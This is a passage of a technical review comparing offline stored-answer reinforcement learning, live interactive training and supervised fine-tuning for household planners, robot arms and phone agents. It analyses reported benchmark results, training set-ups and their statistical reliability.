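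The two live methods, VAGEN and ERA, started from the same SFT model, but VAGEN finished 27 points behind on the held-out subsets. ERA's gain on those subsets depended on its dense rewards. Replacing its per-token value estimates with one estimate per turn raised its five-subset average from 58.8% to 65.2%, a larger difference than the gap between ORBIT and the larger ERA model. On this benchmark, the design of live training matters more than the choice between live and stored-answer training.

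The ranking from the main comparison is reversed among the 3-billion-parameter models, where ERA's final score is 8.8 points above RoboGPT-R1's, a gap of about two standard errors. But ERA was already 10.8 points ahead after SFT, so reinforcement learning did not create its lead.

A method's gain also depends on the model it starts from. Chen and colleagues tried live training after six SFT recipes. On held-out EB-ALFRED tasks, it added 3 or 4 points after two of the recipes and 11 to 13 after the other four. Across recipes, the score after SFT correlated with the final score at 0.88 to 0.97, depending on the benchmark and on whether the tasks were held out. A team with a weak SFT model would probably gain more from improving that model first than from choosing between stored answers and live interaction.

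Chen and colleagues also sorted errors on held-out tasks into perception, reasoning and planning errors. SFT on the richer data reduced all three, while live training mainly reduced reasoning and planning errors. One would expect this from practice at acting, but nobody has published the same analysis for ORBIT, whose reward also favours better plans.

### What more imitation achieves

Wu and colleagues compared several training sequences, including a control that replaces ORBIT's reinforcement learning with more SFT on the same trajectories.

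| Training | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 14.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.4% | 17.6% |
| SFT only | 57.3% | 13.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, then SFT | 59.2% | 11.4% |
| SFT, then more SFT | 66.8% | 11.6% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 22.4% |

On EB-ALFRED, additional supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised the score by 9.5 points. Reinforcement learning scored 5.6 points higher than the additional SFT, a difference of 14 tasks, or about 1.4 standard errors. The gap was largest on Base tasks, the type in ORBIT's reinforcement learning data, where reinforcement learning scored 86% and SFT scored 71%. On the other four subsets, reinforcement learning averaged 69% and SFT about 66%.

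The model trained only by imitation scored 66.8%, compared with 67.2% for the larger ERA model. A model can average in the high sixties on EB-ALFRED with stored-answer rewards, live interaction, or no reward at all, so scores on this benchmark are weak evidence of which signal teaches a planner to act well.

The order of the stages matters too. When SFT followed reinforcement learning, the model scored only 1.9 points higher than with SFT alone, so imitation seems to have overwritten most of what the model had learned in the first stage.

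On EB-Habitat, by contrast, all three versions that ended with SFT scored slightly below the untrained model, while both versions that ended with reinforcement learning scored above it. The full method completed 27 more tasks than the version with more SFT, a gap of more than three standard errors. Taken at face value, this is the best evidence in the paper that some of what a model learns from stored-answer rewards carries over to a new environment.

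A test outside robotics weakly supports the same conclusion. On SpatialEval, a set of questions about maps, mazes and grids, overall accuracy was 47.5% for the base model, 48.8% after SFT and 50.3% after reinforcement learning. The improvement did not extend to every task, since accuracy on mazes rose from 25.6% to 32.8% with SFT but fell to 26.0% after reinforcement learning.

### Why ORBIT's score doubled in a year

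In the 2025 version of the paper, Wu and colleagues reported 35.6% for the same framework on EB-ALFRED. Chen and colleagues list that model at 41.6%. Both figures come from the same results, but the higher one leaves out Long Horizon, where the model completed 6% of the tasks. Liu and colleagues report a lead of 20.33 points over earlier work on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which fits the 2025 version but not the 2026 one.

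Leaving out Long Horizon accounts for 6 points of the rise to 72.4%. Most of the other 30.8 points probably came from better SFT, since reinforcement learning raised the Base score by about the same amount in both versions. The reinforcement learning stage barely changed, with the same samples, accuracy formula, learning rate, number of plans per prompt and filter.

SFT changed more than the dataset descriptions suggest. The first version describes a set of 4,245 samples, but its settings limit training to 1,000. The training log confirms that the limit applied, since the run processed about 3,000 samples (21,112 seconds at 0.142 samples per second), or three passes over 1,000. The log of the 2026 run matches a single pass over all 8,839 samples, so that run used almost nine times as many different examples.

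The SFT examples were probably better in 2026 as well. Wu and colleagues had warned in 2025 that their SFT data might contain poor trajectories, and this time they kept only runs that completed the task. They also raised the maximum example length from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. The old limit may have cut some examples short, because EB-ALFRED prompts include the full list of permitted actions.

The new SFT data look much like ERA's. The two sets have 8,839 and 8,834 samples, and the published examples use the same section names and markers around the reasoning and the action. Wu and colleagues do not mention a connection, and the resemblance may only mean that both teams adopted the same format. If the sets did share episodes, ORBIT and ERA would have started from more similar data than is apparent from their papers, and the comparison between them would be fairer.

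### The EB-Habitat scores may belong to the older model

ORBIT's average on EB-ALFRED rose by 30.8 points between the two versions, but its EB-Habitat scores did not change. The final model scores 56%, 8%, 18%, 16% and 14% on the same five subsets in both papers. A model with a new SFT stage would be unlikely to repeat all five scores, so the 2026 table probably reuses the 2025 model's results.

If so, the scores of 22.4% on EB-Habitat and 72.4% on EB-ALFRED come from different models. The comparison with more SFT would also be less reliable, since that control appears only in the 2026 version and may have had a different first stage. Testing the current model on EB-Habitat would settle this without new training.

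Even if the scores are current, ORBIT's lead over ERA on EB-Habitat is small. ORBIT completed 56 of the 250 tasks and ERA completed 45, a difference of about 1.2 standard errors. Eight tasks of that 11-task lead are in the Base subset. There is stronger evidence that ORBIT improved on its untrained base model, since it completed 21 more tasks, a difference of about 2.4 standard errors.

Neither method produced a planner that performs well in the new environment. InternVL2.5-8B, an open model of similar size with no training for these tasks, scored 19.6%, between ERA and ORBIT. The 2025 version also lists an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, likewise not trained for these tasks, that averages 26.8% on the same five subsets, higher than ORBIT. The evidence supports a modest improvement from a low base for ORBIT, although Wu and colleagues describe its generalization to unseen environments as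 strong.

### Long tasks and the commercial models

The averages for ORBIT and ERA both omit the Long Horizon subset. Live interaction has the best chance of showing an advantage on that subset, because practice at recovering from mistakes should help most there.

ORBIT's older results on this subset are poor. Besides the 6% success rate, Wu and colleagues reported the average share of goal conditions the model met by the end of a task. On Long Horizon tasks, this was 20.5% for the untrained model, 16.5% after SFT and 18% after reinforcement learning. Training taught the model to finish a few long tasks but did not increase the average amount of work it completed. RoboGPT-R1 did much better on these tasks with a different stored-answer reward, so live interaction is not the only possible remedy.

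The omission also affects ORBIT's lead over commercial models. ORBIT's average over five subsets is 7.2 points higher than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four commercial models in the 2026 table. Claude also completed 70% of the Long Horizon tasks, and its average over all six subsets is 66%. ORBIT would need to complete more than 34% of the Long Horizon tasks to stay ahead on that average.

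Wu and colleagues' claim that ORBIT outperforms all closed-source models covers only four, all from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Commercial models have improved a great deal since then, so the table doesn't show how a small trained planner compares with the best models of 2026. On EB-Habitat, ORBIT was far behind even a 2024 model, scoring 22.4% against 70.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

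## What live interaction adds to robustness in robot control

Household planners gained about as much from stored answers as from live interaction, but they leave the walking and grasping to other software. If a robot arm's gripper closes slightly to one side of a cup, the cup may tip over, and the next camera image shows a situation that no error-free demonstration contains. An arm should therefore benefit more than a planner from practice at handling its own mistakes.

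Studies of robot arms find large gains from live interaction, but nearly all compare it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than stored-answer training. A gain over SFT could come from training on the results of actions, or from training on the policy's own attempts, which stored-answer training also does.

### The same variation for imitation and live training

Liu, Gao and colleagues, whose comparison of PPO and GRPO is described above, ran the most detailed of these studies. They used the same pick-and-place task with OpenVLA. Each training episode uses one of 16 objects and one of 16 tables, and the object and plate start at random positions within a rectangle. SFT copies a motion planner's demonstrations of the task, while PPO learns from its own attempts, so both methods train on the same kinds of variation.

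The tests then change one thing or another:

- **Vision:** five new tables, and textures that software lays over the objects and the arm or over the whole image.
- **Semantics:** nine new objects, 16 new receptacles, 16 new ways of phrasing the instruction, and scenes with a second object or receptacle.
- **Execution:** positions outside the training rectangle, a random starting pose for the arm, and an object that jumps to a new place at the fifth step.

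The baseline is the SFT model trained on about 16,000 demonstrations, because using more, up to 64,000, did not help. On new objects and tables, live training passed this model after about 400,000 steps and ended 42.6% better. The 42.6% is apparently relative, since the gap on new objects alone is 26 percentage points.

The table shows success rates for some of the tests. Each rate is an average over three random seeds, with standard deviations of 1 to 8 points.

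| Test | SFT | Live PPO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | 15.7 |
| New table | 71.9% | 84.4% | 12.5 |
| Strong texture on objects and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% | 7.3 |
| Strong texture over the whole image | 50.5% | 66.7% | 16.2 |
| New receptacle | 61.5% | 75.0% | 13.5 |
| New phrasing | 67.2% | 89.1% | 21.9 |
| New object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 26.1 |
| New object and plate positions | 56.8% | 80.7% | 23.9 |
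| New starting pose of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% | 45.8 |
| Object moves during the task | 28.6% | 74.5% | 45.9 |

Live training is ahead on every test. It is also well ahead in the training conditions, although the paper's text calls the two methods comparable there. A gap of about 16 points on a changed task may therefore only mean that the live policy is better at the task in general. To separate robustness from general skill, Liu, Gao and colleagues also measure how much of its original success each policy loses when conditions change. Averaged over all the tests of each kind, the losses are:

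| What changes | SFT | Live PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 18% | 18% |
| Semantics | 31% | 22% |
| Execution | 49% | 17% |

By this measure, live training adds no robustness to visual change. The gain in semantics is moderate and uneven, coming mainly from new objects and new phrasings. A new or distracting receptacle reduces the two policies' success by nearly the same proportion. The gain in execution is much larger and is the main evidence that live interaction makes an arm more robust.

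On new objects, most of the live policy's advantage over the SFT policy comes after the grasp. In the study's training conditions, the SFT policy grasps the right object in 92% of episodes and completes the task in 78%, or about 85 completions for every 100 correct grasps. With new objects, it still grasps the right object in 82% of episodes but completes the task in only 45%, or 55 completions for every 100 correct grasps. The live policy's figure on new objects is 82. In one recorded episode, the SFT policy kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding and never moved on to the plate.

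### Why practice might help

Liu, Gao and colleagues think the live policy does better because it has trained on a wider range of situations. They plotted the gripper's paths during training. The live policy's paths covered more of the workspace and included more orientations, while the SFT policy's paths stayed close to the motion planner's routes. The live policy also learned to try again after a failed grasp. The SFT policy carried on as if the grasp had worked, probably because the planner's demonstrations contain no failed grasps.

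The test in which the object jumps supports this account. Neither policy trained with objects that jump, yet the live policy completed 74.5% of these episodes. During training it would have dropped objects and knocked them aside many times, and a displaced object looks much the same whether the policy or the simulator moved it.

The evidence for this cause is still indirect, consisting of the plots and a few example episodes. A more direct test would add failed grasps and recoveries to the demonstrations and repeat SFT. If that closed most of the gap, the range of situations would matter more than the reward.

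The paper lists three limits: all the demonstrations come from a motion planner, the only task is pick-and-place, and every test takes place in simulation. The first limit matters most for the comparison. A person who controls an arm by hand sometimes misses and corrects the mistake, so human demonstrations would probably contain some of the recoveries missing from the planner's. The SFT model also stopped improving at 78% in its own training conditions, however many demonstrations it had, which suggests that the kind of demonstration limited its performance.

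### Logged preferences against live rewards

The same study contains the nearest thing to a test of offline against live signals for an arm. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of recorded attempts, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair it minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(\zeta_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(\zeta_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta_l)}\right]\right),$$

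where ζ_w is the preferred attempt, ζ_l is the rejected one, π_ref is the model before training, σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength of the effect. When training starts, the two models are identical, the bracket is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. It falls as the policy makes the preferred attempt more likely relative to the rejected one. The arm makes no new attempts.

PPO did better than DPO in runs with two random seeds. Liu, Gao and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is a distribution mismatch between the logged data and live use, a problem that stored-answer training shares. The other is that the sparse reward made it hard to tell which of two attempts was better, because an arm that nearly reaches the object and one that moves in the wrong direction both score 0. The method they adapted originally used a richer reward, including scores from a language model, so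 DPO may have been at a disadvantage here for reasons unrelated to its use of logged data.

The DPO result is only weak evidence about stored-answer rewards. DPO takes its situations, actions and preferences from a fixed log, which makes it a form of offline reinforcement learning. A stored-answer method would show the model a recorded image, sample new motor commands from the current policy and score them against the planner's commands. None of the arm studies discussed here tests such a method.

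That omission matters because stored-answer training can also generalize better than SFT. ORBIT, for instance, seems to have done better than extra SFT in an unfamiliar household environment. Chu and colleagues also found, in a card game and visual navigation, that models tend to memorize with SFT and generalize with reinforcement learning. Some of the robustness that arm studies find after live training could therefore come from reinforcement learning in general.

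### Learning from very few demonstrations

Live training has a more obvious advantage when demonstrations are scarce. In *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tan, Dou and colleagues (2025) introduced RIPT-VLA, which trains a policy in the simulator and rewards it only for success. The method compares each attempt's reward with the average for the other attempts from the same starting scene, and discards groups in which every attempt had the same result. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used a version of GRPO with the same kind of filter and sampled actions more randomly to encourage the arm to try new movements.

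Both teams tested on LIBERO. Its hardest standard set, LIBERO-Long, has ten longer tasks. QueST, in the table below, is a small policy with 20 million parameters.

| Policy and task | Demonstrations | After SFT | After live training |
|---|---|---|---|
| QueST, familiar goal in a new scene (best of five pairs) | 1 | 3.5% | 97.2% |
| QueST, new goal in a familiar scene (average of five pairs) | 3 | 0.7% | 59.7% |
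| QueST, new goal in a familiar scene (average of five pairs) | 10 | 29.4% | 79.7% |
| QueST, LIBERO-Long | 5 per task | 50.2% | 71.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT in SimpleVLA-RL, LIBERO-Long | 1 per task | 17.1% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT in SimpleVLA-RL, LIBERO-Long | 50 per task | 86.5% | 98.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT in RIPT-VLA, four LIBERO sets | 50 per task | 96.7% | 97.5% |

The rise from 3.5% to 97.2% is less remarkable than it looks because live training adapted a skill that the policy already had. Before it saw the single demonstration, the policy had trained in another scene on 50 demonstrations of the same goal, such as turning on a stove and putting a pan on it. When the goal changed instead of the scene, the policy needed more demonstrations and reached a lower success rate.

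The SimpleVLA-RL result on LIBERO-Long is more useful as evidence. Training on one demonstration per task and then live in the simulator gave 91.7%, while SFT alone on 50 demonstrations per task gave 86.5%, so simulator practice more than made up for the 49 missing demonstrations. Li and colleagues also report that the policy found movements absent from its demonstrations, such as pushing an object into place when the demonstrations showed it being grasped.

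Live training can also use starting scenes that have no demonstration, only an initial arrangement of objects. Tan and colleagues gave one policy SFT on a single demonstration, then trained it live on more and more of these scenes, and its success rose significantly. SFT cannot learn from such scenes, and a stored-answer reward cannot score attempts at them until someone supplies the answers.

These results mainly concern training with fewer demonstrations. The tests use training tasks with new starting arrangements, so they cover modest changes of position but not a moved camera, different lighting or an object that slips. Live training added only 0.8 percentage points to the success rate of a policy that already succeeded 96.7% of the time.

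### Perturbed versions of LIBERO

High scores on LIBERO are a poor guide to robustness. *RageVLA* (2026) notes that recent models average well above 90% on LIBERO's standard tests. On LIBERO-PRO, a variant that moves the objects or changes the task, several of those models score zero on almost every test of these two changes. The best model, π0.5, averages 0.11 out of 1.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built another variant with seven kinds of change and tested ten models on it. The ten included plain OpenVLA-OFT and the policy that Tan and colleagues had trained live from it, so comparing the two shows what live training changed.

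| What changes | OpenVLA-OFT | With live training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 97.5% | +0.4 |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 58.3% | −1.4 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 36.7% | −0.5 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 80.1% | −1.4 |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 87.9% | +2.1 |
| Background | 92.4% | 90.4% | −2.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 73.8% | −2.9 |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 76.5% | −0.6 |

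The live policy scored lower on six of the seven changes. The differences are small and could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a general gain in robustness. The result for the starting pose is the most surprising, because Liu, Gao and colleagues found one of their largest gains under the same kind of change.

The two studies differ in how much the policy had left to learn. OpenVLA-OFT already succeeded in almost every standard episode, so most groups of attempts would contain only successes, and RIPT-VLA discards such groups. The arm would also seldom leave its usual path. The policy of Liu, Gao and colleagues started out poor and made many mistakes in scenes that varied much more. This difference fits the idea that the range of situations matters for robustness, and it implies that simply running an already successful policy in a simulator will not make it robust.

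Live training also cannot teach a policy to use information it doesn't need for the reward. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success on one of LIBERO's sets hardly changed. When they changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, success dropped nearly to zero, and the arm often still went for the original object. If each training scene always comes with the same goal, a policy can get the full reward without reading the instruction. More episodes of that kind would not change this, but varying the goal within a scene would.

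*AgenticRoboRL* (2026) reports a more positive result on the same benchmark. It trains a planner that directs a frozen vision-language-action model, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning, and neither stage includes LIBERO-Plus's changes. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate under all seven types of change, from 2.2 points for object layout to 7.0 points for lighting. After reinforcement learning, the planner succeeded in 1,547 episodes that the SFT version had failed, but it also failed in 999 that the SFT version had completed. The net gain of 548 episodes is far too large to be chance.

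The large gain under new lighting also complicates the earlier finding that live training adds no visual robustness. A planner may be able to retry when the arm model misjudges a dim scene. Better recovery would then raise the score without any improvement in the arm model's vision.

Varying the training data is another way to prepare for such changes. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus data averages about 81% over the seven categories, compared with 73% for the plain version and 72% for the live-trained version in the table. RageVLA also scores high on LIBERO-PRO by augmenting its training data, with a policy of only 0.21 billion parameters. For changes a team can foresee, such as a moved camera, varying the data may work better than more practice in unaltered scenes.

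### Disturbances that training never included

Interaction may protect a policy only against the disturbances it meets in training. The most direct test of this comes from agents that operate Android phones. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AnTrap, a set of 236 phone tasks, each of which can also run with a "trap", such as an unexpected pop-up, a tap that lands beside the button, or a screen that stops responding. The traps never make a task impossible.

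The team trained two 7-billion-parameter agents with GRPO and a reward for completing the task. They trained one version of each agent on normal phones. They trained ten others with a single type of trap each and tested each one on that same type. The table shows the success rates of one agent, GUI-Owl-7B, averaged over related traps.

| Test | Before | Normal training | Training with the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
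| No trap | 63.1% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| Pop-ups and hidden parts of the screen | 50.4% | 52.1% | 60.4% |
| False or outdated observations | 49.8% | 50.8% | 54.9% |
| Altered actions | 57.3% | 58.9% | 64.0% |
| Frozen screens, sudden app switches and loops | 34.8% | 35.4% | 36.8% |

Normal training raised success by 6.8 points without traps, but by less than 2 points on average with each kind of trap. An agent trained with pop-ups or hidden parts of the screen gained about 10 points when it faced them again, and did about as well on normal tasks as the agent from normal training. The other agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, showed the same pattern.

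Even normal training, without the traps, improved results for 19 of the 20 combinations of agent and trap, though usually by only a point or two. Training with a disturbance did not always help much, since agents trained with loops gained less than one point on them. Gan and colleagues suggest that the agents rely too much on the current screen and too little on what happened before.

Normal training brought the largest gains, 3 points or slightly more, for taps in the wrong place and for the wrong type of action. Agents make these mistakes in ordinary practice, whereas pop-up advertisements appear regardless of what the agent does. The arm that coped with a jumping object fits this pattern, because objects also move when an arm fumbles. Interaction may therefore protect mainly against disturbances that resemble the results of the policy's own mistakes. AnTrap offers only weak support for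 this idea, because differences of 2 or 3 points across 236 tasks could be due to chance.

Phone control is also only loosely comparable to robot control. Both a phone agent and a household planner choose discrete actions, but a wrong tap rarely breaks anything. Each specialized agent faced only its own type of trap, so the experiment doesn't show whether practice with pop-ups helps with frozen screens. For a household robot, the cautious conclusion is that the simulator should deliberately include likely disturbances, such as a drawer that sticks.

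### From the simulator to a physical robot

Most of the gains so far come from simulators, and the relevance of those gains depends on what the simulator is for. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers confuse solving a simulator, which means finding the best possible policy for it, with using it as a stand-in for a robot or other system that has to learn while in use. Methods that run many copies of a scene or reset it to a chosen state are well suited to solving a simulator, but a robot learning in someone's kitchen has only one kitchen and cannot reset it.

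The live methods described here depend heavily on such copies and resets, so their results are weak evidence of how well a robot would learn after delivery. The two goals also call for different measures. In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026), success often peaked and then fell towards zero when the vision-language part of the model was frozen. A team that only wants a good policy can go back to a version saved before such a decline, but a robot learning on the job would already have been failing at its tasks while its success rate fell.

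Vandergrift and colleagues set aside a third case, in which a policy trains in a realistic simulator and then moves to a physical robot. Copies and resets are legitimate there, but the simulator has to be realistic enough. Li and colleagues report that their simulator-trained policies outperformed SFT on physical robots without any real-robot data. *VLA-Precision* (2026) reports real-world gains of 24% and 20% for RL-Co, which adds real demonstrations to simulator training. It also reports that the gap between simulation and reality still limits how reliably policies transfer. Simulator training also cannot replace the initial imitation stage. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), the RL-Co paper, a version without SFT on the task never succeeded on the physical robot.

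A simulator can identify the better policy even if its success rates are inaccurate. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested five policies in a simulator and on a physical arm, with 45 episodes each, and the two rankings were identical, though the error margins were wide. *DreamFAR* (2026) made a similar comparison with a learned simulator, in which a model predicts what the camera would show. Average task progress in the simulator correlated with progress on the real robot at 0.71, though the simulator tended to overestimate real progress. The correlation is based on only six data points and could be due to chance.

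One of the SO-101 policies was a language-model agent and the others had copied simulated demonstrations, so none had practised in the simulator by trial and error. A policy that trains live has far more opportunity to find flaws in the physics, as the navigation agents did when they slid along walls. A simulator that ranks imitation policies correctly could still overrate a policy that has learned to exploit those flaws.

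Training on the physical robot avoids this problem. In *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the robotics company Physical Intelligence kept a large vision-language-action model frozen and trained a small network to adjust its movements. The robot practised four precise tasks, including driving a screw and plugging in an Ethernet cable. A person reset the scene, labelled each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes took over the controls. Training used 400 to 1,000 attempts per task, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data, and raised success on a difficult screw task from 20% to 65%.

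The team trained mainly on the hardest few seconds of each task but also tested whole tasks, where earlier movements leave the arm and objects in more varied positions. Overall success was lower on whole tasks, but live training still raised it by 40% on the screw task and 60% on fastening a zip tie. The policy therefore coped with some variation caused by its own earlier actions. The study did not include deliberate disturbances such as moved objects or new lighting.

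Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the large model on the human corrections, in the style of DAgger, without any reward. On the Ethernet task, the resulting policy was about as successful as the one trained with live reinforcement learning, but it was slower, because imitation is limited by the speed of the people it copies. Half of the reinforcement learning policy's insertions were faster than every human demonstration. When a first attempt failed, that policy pressed and wiggled the connector, a movement that nobody had shown it. On this task, corrections in the situations the robot reached were enough for reliability, and the reward mainly added speed. However, the original model already plugged in the cable fairly reliably, so the reward had little room to improve success.

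## Methods that combine stored answers with interaction

Live practice needs a simulator, or a robot and a person to reset it, while a policy trained only on stored answers never sees the results of its own actions. Several methods try to restore part of this link between action and result with less live practice. The simplest only put the policy's own outputs into its history. Others estimate the consequences of its actions or train a model to predict them, and some use stored data to reduce the time spent in a live simulator.

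### The policy's own history on recorded screens

UI-S1, the phone-agent method of Lu and colleagues, treats a recorded expert episode as a stand-in for a live phone:

1. The model sees a recorded screen and a history of its own earlier reasoning and actions.
2. It writes new reasoning and an action, and a program compares the action with the expert's.
3. If the two match, the model moves on to the next recorded screen.
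4. If they differ, a patch writes the expert's action into the history in place of the model's, and the episode continues. Once the model has used up its patches, the next mismatch ends the episode.

The screens and correct actions come from data, the policy supplies the actions and most of the history, and no environment runs. The reward for a step is

$$r_t = 0.1\,f + 0.4\,f k + 0.5\,f k m,$$

where f, k and m are each 1 or 0, for correct format, the right kind of action and an exact match. A tap in the wrong place therefore earns 0.5. UI-S1 also gives each step credit for the steps that follow:

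$$R_t = \sum_{j=t}^{e} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r_j$$

Here e is the next step at which the model departs from the expert, or the last step if it never does, and γ is 0.5. A correct step followed by two more correct steps and then a misplaced tap has a return of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.06, or 1.81. If the misplaced tap comes immediately afterwards, the return is only 1.25. The advantage then has two parts:

$$A_t = \frac{R_T-\operatorname{mean}(R_T)}{\operatorname{std}(R_T)} + \omega\,\frac{R_t-\operatorname{mean}(R_t)}{\operatorname{std}(R_t)}$$

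The first part compares the sampled episodes by their return at the final step T, and the second compares them at step t. Lu and colleagues set ω to 1, which gives the two parts equal weight.

Without any SFT, this training reached 30.4% on AndroidWorld, against 15.7% for GRPO with the expert's history, a difference of about 17 of the 116 tasks. It also scored 4 to 17 points higher on the other three live tests. With SFT first, the AndroidWorld result rose to 34.0%. Lu and colleagues report this both as a gain of 12.0 points over the untrained model's published score of 22.0% and as a gain of 19.1 points over the 14.9% it scored in their own run. The 19.1-point gain is the fairer comparison, since all their other runs used the same set-up as the 14.9% run.

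The patches account for only part of the gain. When the episode ended at the first mismatch, the model reached 30.0%, compared with 21.7% after SFT alone. Allowing one patch raised this to 34.0%, and unlimited patches to 34.5%. The style of the patched history also matters. When a different model wrote reasoning to go with the expert's action, success fell to 24.6%, below the 30.0% reached without patches. Credit for later steps helped too. In runs without patches, the model matched 15.4% of recorded tasks from start to finish, but only 11.2% when γ was set to 0.

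### Chains of separate samples

*SOLAR-RL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds episodes from recorded phone tasks. It samples eight responses at every recorded step, then joins all the first responses into one chain, all the second responses into another, and so on. A program cuts each chain at its first invalid action. A tap counts as valid if it lands close enough to the expert's, and typed text counts if it shares enough words with the expert's.

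Each chain gets a total reward of

$$R_{\text{traj}} = \text{average step score} + \frac{T}{N} + \text{success},$$

where T is the length of the chain, N is the length of the expert's episode and success is 1 or 0. A chain that covers six of ten steps with an average score of 0.9 gets 1.5, and one that completes the task with the same average gets 2.9. The method then divides this total among the steps so that only valid steps before the breakdown get positive rewards, whereas ordinary GRPO penalises the whole of a failed attempt.

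SOLAR-RL averaged 33.7% on AndroidWorld over four runs, almost the same as UI-S1, which starts from the same 7-billion-parameter model. On recorded tasks of 14 or more steps, its accuracy peaked at about 66%, while GRPO with a sparse reward levelled off at 58% to 60%. But SOLAR-RL samples each step separately, so the actions in a chain need not follow from one another, and the model gets less practice at continuing from its own reasoning than it does in UI-S1.

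Training still took a lot of compute, even without the phone emulator. The run took 60 hours on 32 Nvidia L40S chips, or 1,920 chip-hours, compared with 64 to 80 chip-hours for ORBIT's reinforcement learning on more powerful H200s.

### What would carry over to a kitchen

Both teams tested only screen agents, but a household planner could use the same kind of history without a simulator. ORBIT's prompts list the expert's earlier actions, and a UI-S1-style version would list the model's own actions and reasoning instead. This could be especially useful for an agent like ERA's, which relies on its own written summary of the episode.

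The recorded next image is less reliable in a physical scene than in a graphical interface, where tapping anywhere on a button opens the same screen, so a matching tap leads to the recorded one. "Find a mug" is almost as predictable, although the agent may see the mug from another angle. But "pick up the mug" can match the expert's action and still fail, while the recording shows a successful grasp. For a robot arm, two motor commands are almost never identical, and small differences add up. After ten roughly matching commands, the gripper could be several centimetres from its recorded position.

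A patch also hides the result of a mistake. If the planner opens the fridge when the expert went to the sink, it is still shown the sink next. The patch also overrides sensible choices that differ from the expert's, such as moving the plate before the mug. Zhou, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot expose an agent to situations missing from the data, such as a new pop-up.

### Scoring an action by what the expert could still achieve

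*RoboAgent* estimates the long-term effect of a wrong action without running the episode. Its 3-billion-parameter model acts as a scheduler that decides what to do next, such as search for an object or describe the scene, and the same model then carries out each request. The scheduler reads only text, so it can be trained outside the simulator.

The method, Expert-Induced Policy Optimization (EIPO), starts from an identity that holds for any policy π and expert π*:

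$$\eta(\pi) = \eta(\pi^{*}) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_{\pi^{*}}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here η is the expected total reward, and the expert's advantage A measures how much reward is lost if the policy takes action a and the expert takes over afterwards. The expert's own reward is fixed, so the policy maximises its reward by making these losses as small as possible. If V* is the reward the expert would still collect from a given state, then

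$$A_{\pi^{*}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma V^{*}(s') - V^{*}(s).$$

A program can compute V* from the list of unfinished subtasks, without sampled episodes or a learned value function. EIPO then samples eight outputs per prompt and subtracts the group's average advantage, as GRPO does, but does not divide by the standard deviation.

The identity averages over the states that the policy reaches, but EIPO's offline version takes its states from a dataset. It also uses an assumed next state s'. If the output matches the expert's, s' is the expert's next state. Otherwise, the state stays the same and the reward is 0. Under these assumptions, a match has an advantage of 0, and every mismatch in state s has the same advantage, −(1 − γ)V*(s). With n equally rewarded subtasks left, this equals −(1 − γⁿ). If γ were 0.9, a mismatch would have an advantage of −0.10 with one subtask left and −0.41 with five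 left.

The offline version is therefore an exact-match reward that gives more weight to mistakes made early in a task. It doesn't distinguish a wasted turn from an irreversible mistake, and it penalises any valid alternative that the expert would not have chosen.

*RoboAgent* compares EIPO with GRPO on the same offline data, where GRPO's reward is 1 for matching the expert and 0 otherwise. The paper's ALFWorld tests use camera images.

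| Final stage of training | ALFWorld | EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 73.1% | 64.3% |
| GRPO with a match reward | 69.4% | 65.0% |
| EIPO | 77.6% | 67.0% |

EIPO completed 11 more of the 134 ALFWorld tasks than GRPO, a gap of about 1.5 standard errors, and 6 more of the 300 EB-ALFRED tasks. These results favour EIPO but could be due to chance. The difference was larger in a separate experiment that used live episodes in the text version of ALFWorld, where EIPO averaged 94.8% and GRPO 72.8% over three runs. In that experiment, the simulator supplied the true next state, and EIPO also received credit for each completed subtask while GRPO was rewarded only for success. The result supports dense expert-based rewards but provides little evidence about training without a simulator.

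The choice of offline data also affected EIPO's results. When trained on expert episodes alone, EIPO scored 71.6% on ALFWorld, slightly worse than the agent without reinforcement learning. The 77.6% score came from synthetic episodes in which a program inserted random failures, such as an object that the agent could not find, and had the scheduler go back and try again. Such failures are easy to write for an agent that reads text feedback, but a camera-based agent would also need matching images.

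An earlier stage of training, with one round of simulator use and no reward, provided most of the benefit, far more than EIPO did. This stage came after SFT and, in the style of DAgger, ran the model in the simulator and labelled its outputs with corrections. It raised the ALFWorld score from 44.8% to 73.1%, while a second round of SFT on varied expert data instead lowered the score from 44.8% to 41.8%. On EB-ALFRED, the two kinds of data did equally well. The agent has to search for objects in ALFWorld, whereas EB-ALFRED's "find" action takes it straight to them. Corrections in situations the agent reached itself therefore seem to help most where exploration matters.

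### Training inside a learned simulator

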